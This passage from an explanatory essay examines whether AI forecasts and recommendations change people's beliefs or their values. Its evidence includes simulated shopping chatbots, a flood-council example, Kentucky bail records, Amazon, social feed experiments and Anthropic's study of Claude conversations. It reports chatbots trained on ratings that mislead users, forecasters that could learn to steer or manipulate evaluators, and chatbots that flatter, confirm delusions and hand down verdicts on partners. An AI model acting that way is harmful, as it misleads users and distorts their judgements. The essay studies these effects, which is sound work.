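The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so people could not tell during the conversation which one was serving them badly. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with the utility they got. A company that surveyed customers right after the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

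The study used ten shopping scenarios with answers the researchers had generated in advance, so it is better evidence about how people react to those answers than about how often each model misleads its users. In a separate check of the simulated evaluator, the language model agreed in all ten scenarios with the majority of 30 people about which of two shops gave better service. This doesn't show that the evaluator can stand in for an individual customer, because a majority vote hides differences between people.

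### What hindsight protects

Hindsight simulation protects the evaluator's beliefs by replacing a probability p that the AI system has influenced with one it hasn't influenced. The theory holds the evaluator's preferences θ fixed, so it doesn't cover cases where a simulated outcome changes how the evaluator weighs one consequence against another.

The experiments couldn't have detected such a change either, because the researchers told each participant what to want. A person instructed to buy an 8K television has little room to reconsider how much resolution matters. The outcome each participant learned was also a single fact about the product. A flood council would need to see what happens to a town over several years, and describing that requires choices about order, detail and wording. The simulated outcome is therefore another report *m*, and it can affect the value u(o;m) just as the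 original forecast can.

Suppose a council starts with a weight of 0.8 on deaths, so that plan A scores 4.0 and plan B scores 3.2. A simulation of plan A follows 200 households as they lose their homes. It can't show the ten people the plan saves, because in that future nobody knows who would have drowned. After seeing it, the councillors lower their weight to 0.7, which reduces plan A's score to 1.0. The simulation of plan B shows only 20 demolitions and leaves the weight at 0.8, so plan B still scores 3.2. A forecaster trained on these ratings would learn to write reports that lead councils to plan B, even though every simulation was accurate and plan A was better by the council's original weight.

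In one respect, this is less worrying than a forecaster that learns to manipulate its readers directly. If the simulation is separate from the report, the forecaster can't control how the future looks to the evaluator. It can raise its ratings only by steering the council towards whichever plan has the more agreeable simulation. But the separation has to last throughout training. If the same network writes the reports and the simulated futures, and the makers keep updating it on the ratings, it could learn to write futures that make evaluators give higher ratings. The makers could prevent this by using a fixed copy of the network for the simulations.

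The weight the councillors now give to losing a home might also be better than the old one, because they may not have understood what the loss involves until they saw it. However, the weight rose partly because a simulation can show a demolished house but not a death that the flood defence prevented. The makers could correct this imbalance by also simulating the future without any flood defence, so that the council sees who drowns. They could also show the councillors simulations of both plans before asking them to rate either, so that the councillors apply the same weight when judging both. The comparison would then be consistent, although the weight would still depend partly on how the simulations presented events.

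Some newer training methods adjust how much each goal counts as the user's preferences change. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes an emotional support chatbot whose training simulates the user's future. Each reply is scored on how much it soothes the user and how much it helps them think the problem through. The weight given to each score depends on the simulated user's current preference, because a person who wants comfort at first may want practical guidance later. This makes sense if people's needs change on their own, but a reply can also affect what the user wants next. If developers rewarded whole conversations this way, the chatbot could earn a higher reward by leading people to want whichever kind of help it was better at giving.

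A forecaster's makers could instead ask councillors, before and after the simulation, how they weigh homes against deaths, and use a rating for training only if both answers favour the same plan. In the flood example, the council's weight falls from 0.8, which favours plan A, to 0.7, which favours plan B, so the makers would leave that case out. Training would then not reward the forecaster for a change in weights that reverses the council's choice. But the forecaster would also get no feedback on the closest decisions, where councils probably need the most help.

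## Records from courts, online platforms and chatbots in use

Bail judges in Kentucky already had an algorithm's forecasts of defendants' risk when a state law added recommendations based on those forecasts in June 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to test whether judges who already knew a defendant's predicted risk would decide differently once they also received a recommendation. Unlike the simulations, these records concern real judges and defendants.

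### Kentucky's bail recommendations

After an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer interviews the defendant and phones a judge, who decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail. Albright calls a decision not to require money "lenient bail". During the study period, officers used a checklist, mostly about criminal history, to predict whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A score of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

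The 2011 law recommended lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk cases and made no recommendation for high-risk ones. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The scoring method stayed the same. But the cut-off between moderate and high risk reflected a value judgement by the legislature, since 90% of cases fell below it and judges had previously given lenient bail in only 32%. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to set the cut-off at 4 points instead of 14.

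Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, leaving out offences for which the same law had told police to issue citations instead of making arrests. In one comparison, Albright took the change in the rate of lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk cases and subtracted the change among high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. By this measure, the law raised the rate of lenient bail by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%.

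In another comparison, Albright used only cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are about equally risky, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Those with 13 had also fared better before the law took effect, partly because the officer described them as "moderate" and partly because fewer of them had felony convictions. Albright therefore subtracted the gap between the two groups before the law from the gap after it.

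| Cut-off | Gap in lenient bail before the law (points) | Gap after the law (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low or moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate among defendants just above the cut-off.

Part of that increase might come from the forecasts themselves, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. The lower cut-off in the table helps to measure this. Defendants on both sides of it got the same recommendation, so only the label differed. The label produced a gap of 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). For the other 20%, the label was new. The corrected estimate is

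effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × effect of the label "moderate" instead of "high"

The label's effect is between zero and 8.1 points. It would be 8.1 points if the label explained the whole of the earlier gap. The recommendation therefore raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, in these marginal cases. This range allows for the unknown effect of the label but not for chance variation, and the estimates from before the law are based on less than three months of data.

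Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, yet the share given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Together, the results are strong evidence that the recommendations changed decisions without giving judges a new forecast.

### Less blame or different values

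Albright thinks the recommendations made mistakes less costly for judges. In Albright's model, a judge requires money when

P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct

where the costs are to the judge's own reputation. Suppose that a defendant who has to post money has a 50% chance of staying in jail, that detention costs the judge 1, and that misconduct after lenient bail costs 4. The judge will require money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12.5%. If a judge who followed the recommendation can say so afterwards, and this halves the cost of misconduct to 2, the threshold rises to 25%.

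According to a summary of the paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the paper concludes that algorithms work "through preferences as well as predictions". A judge in this model may care about liberty and public safety exactly as before, although that wording could suggest a change in values. The law has changed what happens to the judge if a release goes wrong. If we list the judge's reputation among the outcomes, the probabilities *p* change, because blame has become less likely, and the values *u* stay the same. The distinction matters little for defendants, since judges now trade liberty against safety at a new rate.

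Elections provide some evidence that blame affects whether judges follow recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive election. The judges returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards, which they would have had no reason to do if their values had changed.

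The Kentucky data don't prove that blame explains the effect, however. Albright tested the blame theory against the theory that recommendations matter only because they reveal the risk level, but other explanations also predict more lenient bail. The levels rank defendants without giving a percentage, so a judge might infer from the recommendation that "moderate" defendants are safer than they sound, which would be a change in belief. That explanation fits poorly for defendants with no risk factors, whom judges already considered safe. Judges might also have taken the recommendation as an instruction about their job, or the law might have persuaded them that jailing people for lack of money is wrong.

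If it did persuade them, the effect seems not to have lasted. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) used more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the changes in bail eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found a similar pattern in felony sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but they appeared to use the scores less over time. This counts against a lasting value change in most judges. It also fits poorly with the blame explanation, under which the effect should last as long as the recommendation protects judges who follow it.

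### Recommendations as reference points

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the same problem more generally. A judge can err by jailing someone who would have behaved well, with a loss of J, or by releasing someone who then offends or misses court, with a loss of R. Without a recommendation, the judge releases a defendant if the estimated risk is no more than J/(J + R).

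In the model, a recommendation gives the judge information, which can change the estimate of risk. It also becomes a reference point, so a mistake that results from departing from it carries an extra loss, *d*, for the judge. This extra loss moves the threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess allow *d* to differ between the two kinds of mistake, but this example uses one value for both, with J = 1, R = 3 and *d* = 1.

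| Recommendation | Release if the risk is no more than | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| None | J/(J + R) | 25% |
| Jail | J/(J + R + d) | 20% |
| Release | (J + d)/(J + R + d) | 40% |

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 30% will jail the defendant if the algorithm makes no recommendation, but with the same risk estimate will release the defendant if the algorithm recommends release. In the notation of the split, the judge is using u(o;m) instead of u(o).

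The extra penalty, *d*, might come from institutions, because a doctor who departs from recommended practice and harms a patient has more to explain than one who followed it. Or it might come from psychology, as prospect theory would predict if people treat the result of taking the advice as their reference point. If losses count twice as much as gains, *d* equals the ordinary penalty for the mistake, which is 3 for a wrongful release. The threshold after a recommendation to jail then falls to 1/7, or about 14%.

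It is hard to tell from records of decisions which account is right. In the example, a recommendation to release raises the threshold from 25% to 40% by adding 1 to the weight the judge gives to wrongly jailing someone. Albright's explanation would produce the same threshold by lowering the weight given to a wrongful release from 3 to 1.5. But if nobody else will ever review a decision, fear of blame should have no effect, whereas aversion to losses could still make the judge follow the advice.

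McLaughlin and Spiess proved that following advice too closely can make decisions worse than having no advice, because judges stop using what they alone know about the defendant. One of their remedies is an algorithm that gives no recommendation when its prediction is least certain. They also note that a plain forecast can act as a recommendation, for example when a doctor takes a high risk score as advice to order a test. Flood forecasts could also act as recommendations, even if the forecaster never ranks the plans, when councillors expect to be blamed for choosing the plan with the worse-looking number.

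### Amazon's book recommendations

Online platforms have longer records than most courts, though mainly of what people click, buy or rate. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) examined whether Amazon's recommendations had made it harder for readers to change their preferences between 1998 and 2018. The study's theory is that companies profit from customers whose tastes don't change because they are more predictable.

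Rystrøm used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which other researchers had developed for film ratings. It works in three steps:

1. For each reader and each category, such as thrillers, add up the reader's ratings, counting a book more if it fits the category better. The total is the reader's "revealed preference" at that time.
2. Work out the reader's normal range, which is the recent average plus or minus two standard deviations.
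3. When the preference goes from above the range to below it, count this as a change and add up all the values in between. The more a reader has to rate before the change shows, the higher the barrier.

The barrier rose by about 1.8% a year after adjustment for how much people rated, or roughly 43% over the 20 years. The trend was far too steady to be chance, but it is only weak evidence that the recommendations caused the rise. The study had few observations from the early years and no comparison group of readers who saw no recommendations. Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's system learns from, since it relies heavily on browsing and purchases. Rystrøm concludes that the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

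The sample is also unusual, because only about 50,000 of the roughly 15 million people in the dataset rated enough books and changed enough to have a score. Someone whom the recommendations had permanently confined to thrillers would not appear in the results, because only people who eventually moved on to other books could be scored. The study also inferred tastes from ratings, but someone's ratings of thrillers may fall because they read some bad ones. And a taste in books is quite different from a view about how many homes a life is worth.

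### Experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can assign different social media feeds at random, so experiments on them can supply the missing comparison group. A feed's ranking algorithm determines what people see first, as a report's layout does, though a feed doesn't forecast anything.

Some large changes to social media feeds have had no detectable effect on attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two experiments published in 2023 that altered the algorithms behind people's own Facebook and Instagram feeds. One showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarised opinions in surveys, although many people had expected such changes to work.

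Changing the amount of hostility in a feed seems to have more effect. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity and anti-democratic attitudes up or down. Moving them up increased affective polarization (dislike of people on the other political side), and moving them down decreased it. The paper also reports a separate experiment in which combining personalisation with rewards for engagement in rankings increased the consumption of ideologically extreme material. That experiment measured what people chose to look at, which can change without any change in their opinions.

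*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) also used a browser extension, testing five ranking algorithms that could add posts as well as reorder them on Facebook, X and Reddit. The researchers assigned a seventh of the participants to each algorithm and two sevenths to a control group. They report that ranking algorithms can reduce polarization without sacrificing engagement. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, only 9,386 kept it for at least a week, so the results come from people who were willing to keep it. Participants had the same algorithm throughout, so the experiment could show the effect of using a different feed but not whether that effect would last after people stopped using it.

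Less hostility in a feed could reduce dislike of opponents in at least two ways. People who see fewer furious posts may conclude that the other side is less furious than they thought. That is a change in belief, and a sensible one if the old feed exaggerated the anger. Or they may believe the same things about their opponents but mind them less. In either case, we don't know whether people traded off policies differently afterwards. The contrast with the null results suggests that the tone of what people read may matter more than who wrote it or how it reached them, although the experiments differed in many other ways.

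### Anthropic's study of chatbot conversations

The chatbot records come closest to the subject because one of their categories covers value judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team looked for conversations that could "disempower" users by leading them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not true to their own values, or act in ways that don't fit those values.

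They illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead this person to think the forest is only scrubland, which is a belief change. It might leave their beliefs correct but press them, without their noticing, into thinking that economic needs should come before the environment, which is close to a weight change. Or it might draft a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think, which need not change the person at all.

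To protect privacy, language models read the conversations instead of people. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" in each category. The stronger model also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the chatbot had written.

| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe cases | Signs of actual distortion |
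|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a delusion | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind daily. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software.

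In the typical conversation about values, the user asked for a verdict and the chatbot gave one. It called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and users seldom pushed back. Accepting such a verdict can change both beliefs and values. A user who accepts that their partner is manipulative has a new belief about how the partner behaves and a new judgement of how bad that behaviour is. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of character can belong in either category.

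Forecasts also appear in the study, mostly as a source of false beliefs. Distorted beliefs were often about future outcomes. Chatbots distorted beliefs most often through flattering agreement, and second most often by giving precise answers to questions nobody could answer. Some of the romantic messages they scripted came with probabilities of success.

The main limitation for the prediction-evaluation split is that the value category counts users who delegate their moral judgements to the chatbot. Delegation is one way the split can fail, but the category doesn't cover forecasts that change the values of people who still judge for themselves. If a councillor asked Claude about the flood plans and got an accurate answer that opened with the lives saved, the conversation would probably be rated "none" for value judgements, even if the answer raised the weight the councillor puts on deaths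 from 0.7 to 0.8.

Finding no actual distortion of value judgements is also only weak evidence that none occurred. The method could detect it only if users recognised the harm in the same conversation. People whose values have changed will often approve of the new ones, so the more completely their values changed, the less they would regret it. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the classifier marked some value judgements as actually distorted. Users rated these conversations below average, as one would expect if the signs of distortion included complaints.

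By contrast, conversations with only the potential for distortion got above-average ratings in all three categories. So did conversations in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Real users thus showed the same pattern that gave chatbots an incentive to mislead simulated users. But the researchers also tested a program that Anthropic uses to predict which replies people will prefer. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies didn't change much. Training on that program's scores might therefore do less harm than training on raw ratings, though it wouldn't remove the problem.

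The rates are approximate. The classifier came within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a program that labelled every conversation "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the moderate and severe cases. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was due to changes in the models, changes in who gave ratings, or a greater willingness to confide in a chatbot.

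### Why records rarely identify the kind of change

Most records leave out people's beliefs. Suppose the minutes show that the flood council preferred plan B before it read a report and plan A afterwards. The council may have raised its weight on deaths from 0.7 to 0.8. Or it may have kept the weight at 0.7 but come to believe that plan A would prevent 12 deaths instead of 10, in which case plan A would score 2.4 and plan B 2.2. The minutes would be the same in both cases. The Kentucky case is unusual because the forecasts stayed the same while the advice changed, but even there several explanations remain possible.

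Lasting value change is even harder to find, because someone has to remove the system and check whether people keep deciding as they did with it. This seldom happens on purpose. Albright describes a study of the American immigration agency ICE, where release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its risk assessment. Officers apparently hadn't adopted the more lenient standard as their own. But the agency changed the predictions at the same time, so the officers may have been responding to that change instead.

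A court could collect better evidence by letting all its judges use the system for a year, then withholding recommendations from a random group of them for several months. If those judges kept to the new standard rather than drifting back, this would suggest that the change was lasting. Asking judges to estimate each defendant's risk would help to separate their beliefs about risk from the weight they give it. Ideally, the court would ask different judges for these estimates, as Green and Chen did with their participants.
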